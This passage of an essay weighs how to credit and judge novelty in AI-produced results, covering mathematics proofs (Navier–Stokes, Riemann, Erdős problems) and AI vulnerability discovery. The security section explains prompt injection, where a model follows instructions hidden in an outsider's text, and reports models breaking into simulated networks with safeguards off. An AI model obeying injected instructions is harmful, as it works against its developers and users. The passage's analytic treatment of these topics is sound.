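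How much OpenAI's agents contributed depends on whether they had seen Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler proof. Before OpenAI's announcement, Tao had written that the method in that proof was very likely to extend to Navier–Stokes, so the remaining step looked small for agents that started from it. If the agents never saw the proof, they also had to work out how to keep the force smooth, which would be a much more impressive achievement.

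Set against the eigenweights paper, OpenAI's account leaves much more for people to have done:

| Question | Eigenweights | Navier–Stokes, on OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem? | The mathematicians, from their own earlier work | OpenAI's staff, after hearing a rumour |
| Who supplied the key idea? | Aletheia | The agents, building on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa |
| Who repaired failures? | The card records no repairs by people | The agents, while staff moved them and pooled their findings |
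| Who interpreted the result? | Feng | OpenAI's staff and outside mathematicians |

The proof deserves an A if the agents would have succeeded without the steering, and a C if they would not. OpenAI's manuscript doesn't help decide which, because it lists "OpenAI" as the only author. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay signed by "a worried Belgian researcher", objects that this byline hides who devised the strategy and what the staff did. The byline also fits badly with the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which holds that results have specific authors who take credit and responsibility.

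There was also a private dispute over authorship, though it doesn't show where the mathematical ideas came from. Buckmaster said Bubeck had wanted Alpöge's name left off a paper about OpenAI's result. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck denied trying to strip Alpöge of credit for his own work. Gizmodo quotes Bubeck as saying he could not regard Alpöge as an independent academic once he learned the pair had used Anthropic's models.

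### The November proof and the missing evidence

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. This is the stronger result for the prize problem, because a force of zero is also smooth. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the proof's strategy, which differs from the layered ripples. It starts from a numerical approximation to a flow that repeats its shape at ever smaller scales, then shows rigorously that an exact solution lies nearby. Experts had expected that an approach like this might work.

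The new proof uses a different method, so it gives little evidence of where OpenAI's agents got their ideas in September. Its own origins are also unclear, because Tao's mention of "heavy AI usage" doesn't establish whether the people or the models made the decisive choices. Alpöge's Riemann proof, released the same day, raises a similar question.

Several kinds of evidence would go a long way towards settling the September dispute:

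- *Messages about the rumour.* These would show what OpenAI's staff knew when they launched the agents, and when they decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. Knowing that a rival has just succeeded, and by which route, is a valuable hint even without a single page of the proof.
- *The agents' full logs.* They would show when the idea for keeping the force smooth first appeared, and what the agents had just read. OpenAI offered to let the pair see its prompts, but the prompts alone would not show this.
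- *The training data.* An independent auditor could search it for the pair's drafts, including older ones and any that Alpöge entered.
- *A comparison of the proofs.* Specialists could look for features that OpenAI's proof shares with the pair's private drafts but not with any published paper. As with the First Proof answers, shared notation would be the most telling.
- *A rerun.* OpenAI could repeat the experiment with a model trained only on data from before the pair began, and without steering from staff. Success would show that the model had not needed a leak. Failure would prove little, because the first run may have been lucky.

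No public evidence shows that OpenAI's system used the pair's work. Until some appears, the fairest way to divide the credit is to attribute the strategy to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, the smooth force for Euler to Buckmaster and Alpöge, and the forced Navier–Stokes proof to OpenAI's system. OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on forced Euler. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story are Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

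### Subtracting what the tools can do

Guo takes the opposite approach, subtracting whatever standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and crediting people with the rest.

Guo's proposal would spare editors from having to discover who secretly used a chatbot. Guo argues that nobody can reliably infer hidden AI use from the style of a text, so every paper should face the same baseline. Authors would still disclose what they used AI for, such as finding references or repairing a proof, but not necessarily which product they used. Guo would also give modest credit for a clear account of failed attempts, which would encourage people to keep the kind of record that was missing in the Navier–Stokes dispute.

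The baseline has to be tied to a specific date, as the skilled person is in patent law. A model in late 2026 might reproduce much of Martínez-Zoroa's dissertation, but no language model could have written it in 2021. Guo's method is also vulnerable to contamination, because an evaluator would need a model that had not seen the paper.

Guo's remainder and DeepMind's levels measure different things, so both can be right about the same paper. Lee and Seo filled in the details of Aletheia's outline, and the interaction card credited those details to people. If a standard tool could also have supplied them, Guo would give the two mathematicians no credit for them, but Aletheia wouldn't earn any either, since it didn't do the work.

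## Judging novelty in mathematics

After working out who supplied each part of a proof, an evaluator has to judge how far those parts go beyond earlier mathematics.

### From a standard technique to a new theory

A new theorem is a new instance if its proof uses the technique any specialist would have tried first. Hillel Furstenberg's 1955 proof that there are infinitely many primes was a transfer, because it applied topology, the study of shape and continuity, to a question about numbers. His proof was new even though the theorem had been known for more than two thousand years.

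In mathematics, a new category is a new concept or theory. One of the best known comes from Évariste Galois, who studied which equations can be solved by a formula using only arithmetic and roots. Niels Henrik Abel had proved in the 1820s that no such formula solves every equation of the fifth degree. Galois assigned each equation a *group*, the set of ways to rearrange its solutions that preserve every algebraic relation among them, and showed that the group's structure determines whether such a formula can solve the equation.

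Three tests help to place a proof on this scale:

- *Nearest proof.* The evaluator lists the steps of the new proof beside those of the closest earlier one and marks the steps that have no counterpart.
- *Reuse.* The evaluator looks for other problems that the same method has solved.
- *Uptake.* The evaluator checks whether specialists state their own theorems in terms of the proof's new definitions.

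Galois's work eventually passed all three tests. He died in 1832, Joseph Liouville published Galois's main paper in 1846, and groups became standard tools only later in the century. An evaluator who applied the uptake test in 1840 would have concluded that Galois had added nothing.

The reuse test is easy to misapply, because a theorem's consequences are not uses of its method. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...". These all became unconditional in November, and any other correct proof would have had the same effect. The results show that the theorem is important, but are no evidence that its proof contains a new idea.

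Failing the reuse test is also weaker evidence than passing it. In early September Tao warned that a mostly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He had expected AI tools to help both solve the problem and prepare the next round of progress. If people lose interest in a problem once a machine has solved it, a good method may go unused.

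The uptake test also has a newer problem. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, about half of new mathematics papers now disclose AI contributions. A definition could therefore spread because language models keep repeating it, even if no specialist has found it useful.

### Erdős 728, Erdős 1196 and Tao's trade-off

By January 2026 AI had helped with enough of Erdős's problems for Tao to describe a pattern. The more of the work the AI did, the less difficult or novel the solution tended to be. He sorted the recent solutions into four rough grades:

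1. The AI works entirely by itself and finds a short proof that mostly follows a standard technique.
2. The AI improves an existing solution, for example by turning a partial answer into a full one.
3. People and AI tools work together closely, with the AI proving key steps, and reach a moderately complicated and novel solution.
4. People write a difficult research paper by mostly traditional means and use AI for code, calculations, references or pictures.

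Erdős 728, which GPT-5.2 Pro had solved that month with little help, belongs near the top of this list. It concerns factorials, such as 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. For example, 5! × 7! divides 10! × 2! exactly, even though 5 + 7 exceeds 10 by 2. Erdős asked, roughly, whether *a*! × *b*! can divide *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)! when *a* + *b* exceeds *n* by an amount that grows like the logarithm of *n*.

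The problem depends on how many times each prime *p* divides a number of the form (2*m*)!/(*m*!)². Ernst Kummer proved in the nineteenth century that this equals the number of carries when *m* is added to itself in base *p*. For example, 5 is written as 12 in base 3, and adding 12 to 12 produces two carries, so 3² divides 10!/(5!)², which is 252. The AI solved the problem by finding values of *m* that produce many carries for all the small primes at once. Since Pomerance's older methods also solve it, 728 counts as a new instance under the nearest-proof test.

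Tao's pattern describes which problems people had solved and how, but it doesn't show that human help makes a solution more novel. Mathematicians are more likely to get involved when a problem is hard for the AI, so the difficulty could explain both the human help and the more original solution.

The pattern had a prominent exception by April. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that Liam Price, who had no formal training in mathematics, got ChatGPT to solve Erdős 1196. The problem dates from 1966 and is about *primitive* sets of whole numbers, in which no member divides another. The numbers 6, 10 and 15 form one. For a primitive set *A*, add up

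Σ 1/(*a* log *a*), over every *a* in *A*.

Erdős and two colleagues asked whether, when every number in the set is large, this sum can exceed 1 only by a small amount that approaches zero as the numbers grow. Specialists who had tried the problem first rephrased it in terms of probability. The AI left it in its original form, but Tao told Castelvecchi that its solution implicitly established a link between numbers and probability. Jared Duker Lichtman, a number theorist at Stanford, compared the solution to a chess opening that people had overlooked out of habit and taste.

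The solution to problem 1196 is clearly more novel than the solution to 728, because specialists knew 1196 well and had all started with a different approach. Still, it is an unexpected approach within familiar mathematics, which is less novel than a new concept. Daniel Litt, who had been unimpressed by the earlier AI solutions, called this one "reasonably interesting".

### A search, a transfer and a new step

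Three results from the following months show how differently an AI can reach a major result.

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps built from polynomials, such as the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). Another polynomial map, which sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* − *y*², *y*), undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point, and for the first map it equals 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that any polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant can be undone by another polynomial map.

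Claude found a map that breaks the rule. To check such a counterexample, a reader works out the determinant and confirms that two different inputs give the same output, which means the input can't be recovered from the output. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* says the hard part was searching a vast number of possibilities for the right example. The AI seems to have combined a learned sense of where to look with a great deal of computation.

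As a finding, the counterexample is a new instance of a known concept, since mathematicians already had the concept of a map that would violate the conjecture but had no example of one. It was very important because it settled a question that had been open for more than eighty years. A counterexample might point towards a new concept if somebody explains why it exists and finds a family of others, but the formula alone does not provide that explanation.

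The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. In an ordinary square grid, each point far enough from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, because 3² + 4² = 5² gives eight diagonal steps as well as the four straight ones. Shrinking the grid by a factor of five turns all 12 into unit distances. Larger grids with better-chosen distances give even more pairs per point, and Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement could do much better than these grids, meaning that the number of pairs would never grow as fast as *n*^(1 + δ) for any fixed δ above zero.

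The points of a square grid also form a number system, the Gaussian integers, which are the numbers *a* + *b*i where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. The number of neighbours at a given distance depends on how numbers factor in that system. OpenAI's model built its counterexample from richer number systems that algebraic number theorists had studied for their own reasons. The counterexample is therefore a transfer in the strict sense, and a distant one. According to Quanta Magazine, Timothy Gowers noted that the model relied on "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" but did not think any human should get the credit for the solution.

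The disproof also passed the reuse test quickly. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that one week later, human researchers adapted its core technique to disprove another major conjecture. They had to understand the technique well enough to change it. This reuse is better evidence that the method is fruitful than praise for the original result, though a single reuse does not create a field.

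In August Claude produced a result whose novelty is harder to judge. The Riemann zeta function is a formula whose zeros, the inputs for which it equals zero, control how the primes are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all the zeros that matter lie on one vertical line. Unable to prove this, mathematicians tried to prove that at least some share of those zeros lie on the line, and over several decades they raised that share to 41.6%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) announced a proof that it is at least 67.2%.

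The nearest earlier work consists of two lines of research. The first began in 1973, when Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying how the zeros are spaced. These techniques assumed the Riemann hypothesis, but Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh had recently shown how to use them without it. The second comes from a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri.

Claude combined them in a space where zeros on the line contribute positive directions and zeros off the line negative ones. It then used an inequality that turns averages into a count. A simple inequality of this type shows the principle. Take a list of numbers, some positive and some negative, with sum *S* greater than zero. Let *Q* be the sum of their squares and *P* the number of positive ones. Then

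*P* ≥ *S*² / *Q*.

If some numbers sum to 60 and their squares sum to 90, at least 40 of them must be positive, and we can know this without checking each one. Anthropic says the new step is treating the whole space together, including its positive and negative parts, whereas earlier authors had handled simpler pieces.

James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Scientific American in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the problem had been "in need of a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one. This is strong testimony because Maynard works on this kind of mathematics and has no stake in Anthropic. But a new idea inside a proof is less novel than a new category. Maynard also saw no way for any of these approaches to reach the Riemann hypothesis, even on a very optimistic view, so the method's reach is limited. The result is a combination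 with one original step, which makes it somewhat more novel than a transfer.

It also gives further reason to doubt Tao's trade-off. Jarred Sumner, the Anthropic employee who ran the sessions, is not a mathematician. He asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. After Sumner told it to try again, it ran about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. Two of them developed the key ideas, 13 gave those two suggestions, and 30 tried to find new ideas and failed. The rest checked the arguments or wrote the paper. Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". Claude chose the question itself, since nobody had asked it about the percentage of zeros.

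### The case that AI had built no theory

*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, which the security expert Bruce Schneier posted on his site in August, tries to identify what such results had in common. It sorts them into counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove and new applications of known techniques. None required an extensive new theory. The essay argues that much of mathematics proceeds by identifying the objects central to a question and building a theory around them. AI systems were very strong at searching and recombining but weak at this.

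The argument describes the results up to August well. The Jacobian counterexample and the unit distance disproof fit its two kinds exactly, and the result on zeta zeros roughly fits the second.

It is less certain that this record shows a weakness in AI. Problems that need no new theory will be solved before problems that do, whoever is working on them, so an early list of successes will contain few theories. People had also been asking the models to settle particular conjectures, and once a model has found a counterexample, the request doesn't require it to develop a theory. Mathematicians who build theories often spend years on questions that nobody set them. However, models had attempted hundreds of open problems by August, and if they could build theories easily, some sign of it should have appeared.

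### What the autumn changed

OpenAI's release of 6 October was the first large test. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) counts 377 results in it, slightly more than the 372 problem families in Xie's survey. Citing Quanta's reporting, Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that most came from a single prompt. Xie found no new theory, and a large number of results is not evidence of one, though the breadth of the release impressed many people.

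The result that stood out was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The full Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros have real part ½. Mathematicians had long known that none has a real part of 1 or more, but they had not ruled out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that every zero has a real part below some fixed number less than 1. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that most consequences of the full hypothesis follow from this weaker one.

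The proof needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that one would. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". He and Radziwiłł had pioneered some of the techniques it used, so they were better placed than almost anyone to compare it with the closest earlier work. Their verdict supports the August essay's description of what AI does, but seriously weakens its view that such methods can solve only the easiest problems.

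The quasi-Riemann hypothesis was a famous problem that went unsolved for a century, yet its solution contained no new concept. This case therefore also shows that we can't infer a new concept from a problem's fame or how long it went unsolved.

On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. A solver has to set *n* switches on or off to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. There are 2^*n* possible settings. Computer scientists had found ways to avoid trying them all, but every method still took time that grew exponentially, like *c*^*n* for some fixed *c* above 1. The hypothesis was that this is unavoidable. The AI found a method whose time grows more slowly than *c*^*n* for every such *c*.

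In *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Lance Fortnow (2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. They almost certainly understood the central idea by then, so specialists can apply the nearest-proof test here much sooner than they could for most breakthroughs. According to Anthropic's own paper on 3-SAT, an internal Claude model had found the core of a similar algorithm on 16 October. Systems from two companies reached the same refutation within weeks, which suggests that strong models can derive it from existing mathematics. It doesn't show that the idea was close to what people were thinking, since hardly anyone was looking for such an algorithm.

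Many hardness results in computer science had assumed the hypothesis and lost their support when it was disproved. This shows how important the disproof is, just as the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis show how important that problem is. The evidence for a new category would instead be a second algorithm, for a different kind of problem, that works for the same reason.

A month later OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Matrices are square tables of numbers, and multiplying two of them is one of the most common jobs a computer does. With the method taught in schools, doubling the number of rows and columns multiplies the work by eight. With an exponent of 9/4, it multiplies the work by 2^2.25, or about 4.8. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, which would multiply the work by four.

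The two halves of the proof may belong at different points on the scale. One half is a faster method, published in October. Andreas Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that outside researchers have since re-proved it. Such methods had been improving for decades, so a faster one could well be a new instance or a clever combination. The other half shows that no method can do better. Before November nobody had proved that the exponent was higher than 2, so no existing technique had been strong enough. If AI created a new category in computer science this autumn, it is most likely in this lower bound. The natural next step is to try its technique on other computations that lack a good proven lower bound.

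### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge's claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the hardest case because it is the most important result and the least understood. It also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, for a wider family of functions. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the Lean code contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. In May, Castelvecchi had reported that models could produce proofs of at most three or four pages.

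The note Alpöge published with the code gives a short human account of the ideas. It traces the proof to a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for a related problem, the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields. That problem amounts to showing that the number of solutions to certain equations stays close to the expected number.

Stepanov's trick is to build a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero many times over. The polynomial (*x* − 2)³, for example, is zero three times over at *x* = 2, because its first two derivatives are zero there as well. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats. If it is zero *M* times over at each of *N* solutions, then

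*N* × *M* ≤ *D*, and so *N* ≤ *D*/*M*.

If a polynomial of degree 1,000 is zero ten times over at each solution, there can be at most 100 solutions. This repetition, called *multiplicity*, makes the bound strong.

This fails for ordinary whole numbers because multiplicity depends on derivatives, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute among *automorphic forms*, which are functions with a great deal of symmetry. A *theta lift* is an established operation that turns an automorphic form for one group of symmetries into an automorphic form for another. In the proof, each lift serves as one extra repeat, and the lifts form a chain. Claude suggested that for a sum over the powers of primes up to *X*, the chain should have length √*X*. Alpöge singles out this suggestion as one he expected to astonish other mathematicians. When *X* is a million,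 the chain has about a thousand lifts.

Maier credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating multiplicity with such a chain. Alpöge's note is less clear about this. It says that simple ideas in an easier "toy" setting "led us" to examine chains of lifts, and it credits only the length to Claude by name. Set out by ingredient, the note gives roughly this picture:

| Ingredient | Where it came from | How new it was |
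|---|---|---|
| Stepanov's method | The literature | More than fifty years old |
| A version of it without multiplicity | OpenAI's October release, where Alpöge recognised it | A few weeks old |
| Two ideas joined in a toy setting | Alpöge led the way, working with Claude | One of the two was new |
| Theta lifts | The literature | Established |
| A chain of lifts in place of multiplicity | Alpöge and Claude | Apparently new |
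| A chain of length √*X* | Claude | Apparently new |

The second row means that an argument in OpenAI's release passed the reuse test in about six weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, likewise dates Alpöge's timeline from OpenAI's announcement on 6 October to 16 November. The partnership began before that announcement. Torres cites Quanta's description of months of repeated, expert-guided work, in contrast to OpenAI's single prompts. Alpöge had also prepared for the problem since he was a student.

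Alpöge guided the search to the right setting. He says that Claude then far outpaced him and that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics the proof needed. On DeepMind's scale this is a collaboration. It partly restores the case for Tao's trade-off, since the autumn's best candidate for a new concept in number theory also had the most expert involvement. But results at both ends of the trade-off have advanced a long way since January, when an AI working alone could produce a short proof by a standard technique.

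Specialists have so far said more about the proof's ingredients than about its ideas. Tao wrote on the day of the release that it appeared to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a large set of links between number theory and automorphic forms, along with arithmetic geometry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta something similar. In Torres's summary of his remark, the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Both remarks are consistent with the proof being a transfer or a huge combination, but also with it containing a new concept that unifies the old material, as Galois's groups organised known facts about equations.

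Not everyone who has read Alpöge's note is convinced that there is a clear idea to find. One expert told Quanta Magazine that it "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. Alpöge concedes that parts of his timeline paraphrase a summary by Claude and might make no sense.

On this evidence the proof is at least a transfer, because it applies Stepanov's strategy in a setting where nobody could make it work before. The best argument for a new category is the proof's substitute for multiplicity. Mathematicians have tried for decades to find something over the whole numbers that behaves like a derivative. If chains of theta lifts provide it in general, number theorists will want to define and name it. If the chains work only in this proof, they are an ingenious device but not a new category.

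### Before anyone understands the proof

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be intelligible, shareable, and above all a source of insight, and that AI's proofs have not met this standard. By their definition, AI has not yet produced a proof whose novelty anyone could judge.

They are right that a Lean certificate does not explain anything. But their claim about AI proofs in general is hard to reconcile with the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which number theorists understood within two weeks, or with the unit distance disproof, which people understood well enough to reuse. Their definition also makes an argument's status depend on its readers, so the 17 million lines could become a proof next year if someone explains them, even though the lines would not have changed. It is simpler to call the argument a correct proof now and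 say that its ideas have yet to be found.

In the meantime, an evaluator can search the Lean code for new concepts. The code shows exactly which earlier definitions and theorems each step depends on, so a program can list every definition in the proof, discard those already in Mathlib, and count how many later steps rely on each of the rest. A definition that thousands of steps depend on is a good candidate for a new concept. Many candidates will turn out to be old ideas that nobody had formalised, so specialists would have to check the list. The second version of Rubinstein's guide includes a census of the published results that the Lean code uses, which is a useful start on separating old material from new.

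Shorter versions help too. Alpöge had predicted that others would massively simplify the argument. On 25 November, five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and Rubinstein reports that it passed all his checks the next day. The original was more than 200 times as long, so its length was a poor measure of its novelty.

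Most of the original length evidently had nothing to do with new ideas. Alpöge recalls that Theorem 1 of the 250,000-page prose version began with the observation that a number other than ½ must be either larger or smaller than ½. A step that remains after every rewriting is much more likely to matter. Seventy-six thousand lines are still far too many to read like a paper, but specialists can at least search the readable edition, which has about 300,000 lines, by hand.

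Readers also need to check that they are judging the right argument. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. In such a case, the written proof might contain an original idea that nobody has verified, while the verified code proves the theorem in another way. The Riemann proof at first had no written version to compare with the code. Guides and rewritten versions are now appearing, and each needs to be checked against the code before anyone uses it to identify the proof's idea.

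How quickly specialists digest a proof is another clue to its novelty. Tao ranked three results that appeared on 20 November by how "digested" they were. A proof about the Euler equations already had a human-readable version, the unforced Navier–Stokes proof had a clear strategy but a rough text, and the Riemann proof existed only as code. Experts digest familiar ideas quickly, so a proof that stays obscure after serious effort is more likely to contain ideas unfamiliar to them. But bad exposition and length also make a proof obscure, and the Riemann proof is both badly presented and long. Its obscurity will be evidence of novelty only if specialists still find the proof strange once a short, well-written version exists.

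That work has begun. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Thorne, a leading expert on the Langlands program, spoke to hundreds of mathematicians in a crowded Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December. Scott Aaronson, whose reaction Torres also records, expects distilling the proof's ideas to take years. Tao considers it an advantage that this proof has a human author to ask.

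On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, written without AI. Within about eight hours, Vakil added that readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Readers can discuss Masullo's ideas even though they don't know whether the proof can be repaired. This is the reverse of Alpöge's case, where readers know the theorem is true but can't discuss most of the ideas. A flawed proof can still introduce a good concept, so an evaluator's report should record uncertainty about the proof separately from uncertainty about the ideas.

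Hexagon, a new preprint server described in Quanta Magazine, requires contributors to disclose how much of a paper an AI wrote and how much of it they understand themselves. If journals and laboratories adopted the same rule, readers would know whether the person claiming originality understood the argument.

As of early December 2026, an accurate entry for the Riemann proof would record that it is correct, that it is the first proof of the theorem, and that it came from a collaboration between an expert and an AI. It would classify the proof as at least a transfer and leave undecided whether it contains a new category. The entry should also list what would change this assessment. Alpöge expects the method to extend to the Extended Riemann Hypothesis, but that problem is closely related to the original, so success there would be modest evidence of a new category. The evidence would be much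 stronger if mathematicians outside Anthropic used chains of theta lifts to solve a problem unrelated to the zeros of zeta functions or L-functions.

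## Judging novelty in security research

Security researchers can check whether a particular flaw is new much faster than mathematicians can check whether a result is new, because they keep public catalogues of reported flaws and their types. The catalogues are a poor guide to whether a type of flaw is new, because their maintainers usually add a type only after the field has recognised it.

### Two catalogues

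A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) entry records one flaw in one product. CVE-2014-0160, for example, is Heartbleed, a mistake in the encryption library OpenSSL that let outsiders read private data from the memory of web servers. To check whether a flaw reported by an AI is new, an evaluator starts by searching the entries for the affected product. A match dated before the AI's report shows that somebody else found the flaw first. Finding no match does not prove the flaw is new, because companies fix many flaws without requesting an entry, and attackers keep quiet about the ones they use.

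CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a hierarchy of types of mistake. Heartbleed is an *out-of-bounds read*, CWE-125, in which a program reads past the end of the memory that holds the intended data. This type falls under increasingly general ones, up to "improper control of a resource through its lifetime", which is one of ten broad headings.

The first test of novelty is to find the most specific CWE type that describes the flaw. If a narrow type describes it well, the flaw is a new instance of a known type, however much damage it does. Heartbleed exposed a large share of the web's secure servers, yet programmers had been making the same kind of mistake for decades. If only a broad heading fits, specialists should look more closely, because almost any flaw fits under one.

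The test misses new ways of finding or attacking flaws, because CWE classifies only the flaws themselves. In 2013 Michał Zalewski released American fuzzy lop, a tool that feeds a program altered inputs and keeps those that reach code no earlier input had reached. The tool mostly found familiar memory errors, but it changed how people looked for them. An evaluator should therefore judge separately whether the flaw, the method that found it and the attack it allows are new.

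### Four earlier categories

Return-oriented programming, which Hovav Shacham described in 2007, is a way of attacking a program rather than a flaw in one. Operating systems had begun to block code that arrived as data, which seemed to limit what attackers could do after corrupting a program's memory. Attackers already knew how to reuse whole functions from the program's libraries, but Shacham showed that they could produce almost any behaviour by chaining together much shorter fragments of existing code. The memory corruption still came from an ordinary mistake, so CWE needed no new type. The attack was a new category because it defeated a general defence and worked against unrelated programs.

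Rowhammer is a hardware flaw in which repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can change the data in neighbouring rows. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program could cause these errors, and they produced them in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. Most security categories described errors in programs, but Rowhammer can occur even when every program is correct.

Spectre, which several teams made public in January 2018, exploits the way processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting on it early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the work, but that work still affects the timing of later operations, which another program can use to infer secrets. Researchers soon found a family of related attacks. CWE had no dedicated types for them until February 2024.

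Prompt injection is the hardest of the four to classify. A language model receives its developer's instructions and an outsider's text as one stream, so it may follow instructions hidden in the outsider's text. Simon Willison named the problem in September 2022 after SQL injection, in which a database runs data as a command. CWE added a type for it in November 2024 under the older heading of command injection, which suggests that it is a new form of a known weakness. A better reason to call it a new category is that programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, but that remedy doesn't work for prompt injection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have an equally complete fix.

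In all four cases, the standard defence against the closest known problem failed, and researchers found related problems in other products. Evaluators can check an AI's discovery for both signs without waiting years for the catalogue.

### Flaws in software

Google's Big Sleep is an agent that reads source code and runs programs to check whether suspected flaws are real. In October 2024 it found a memory error in the database software SQLite. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had found a previously unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. The word "exploitable" matters because another team's system had found a less serious SQLite flaw a few months earlier. By August 2025 Google had announced 20 more finds.

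Google's researchers showed Big Sleep recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems that remained unfixed. This is a sensible way to find flaws, but it strongly favours new instances of known kinds of flaw over new kinds, because the search starts from problems people already understand.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge the same August. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and seven teams' systems had to find and repair them without human help. Together they found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs.

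Finding the planted flaws is good evidence of ability, since the answers were not public. None of those flaws was new, because the organisers had written them all. A contest of this kind also can't test whether a system can find new categories of flaw, since organisers can only plant kinds they already know. The 18 real flaws may have been new instances, though the maintainers of one program had found and fixed one of them in parallel.

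The number of flaws found with AI rose sharply in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* reports that the model helped identify 271 flaws in the browser Firefox, compared with 22 in earlier tests with Claude Opus. Fourteen of the 22 were high-severity, but there is no such breakdown for the 271, so the totals are a poor guide to the flaws' importance and a worse one to their categories. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said it had seen no flaw among the 271 that an elite human researcher could not have found.

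Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. As with long-open problems in mathematics, the flaw's age is not evidence that it belongs to a new category.

Difficulty is a poor guide to novelty too. The security company Irregular tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones, 39% of hard ones and none of the "Elite" ones. The model did better on hard challenges than medium ones, so the labels don't closely match what is hard for a model. An Elite challenge might also require a long chain of familiar steps and no new idea.

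### "Original research" on a test network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made a stronger claim about originality in December. AISI builds simulated company networks and measures how far models can break into them. In April, it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a small, weakly defended network, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder network with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12.

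AISI says that both models did original security research. The conditions favoured them because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. But AISI had not planted a route, so the models could not have been following one that its staff had designed.

"Original research" could describe very different kinds of novelty. Every network is slightly different, so any route through one is new in a trivial sense. If the models found unknown flaws in software that real companies use, those flaws are new instances. A report of a successful break-in doesn't establish a new category, which would require a technique that defeats a general defence and that other researchers can reuse on unrelated networks.

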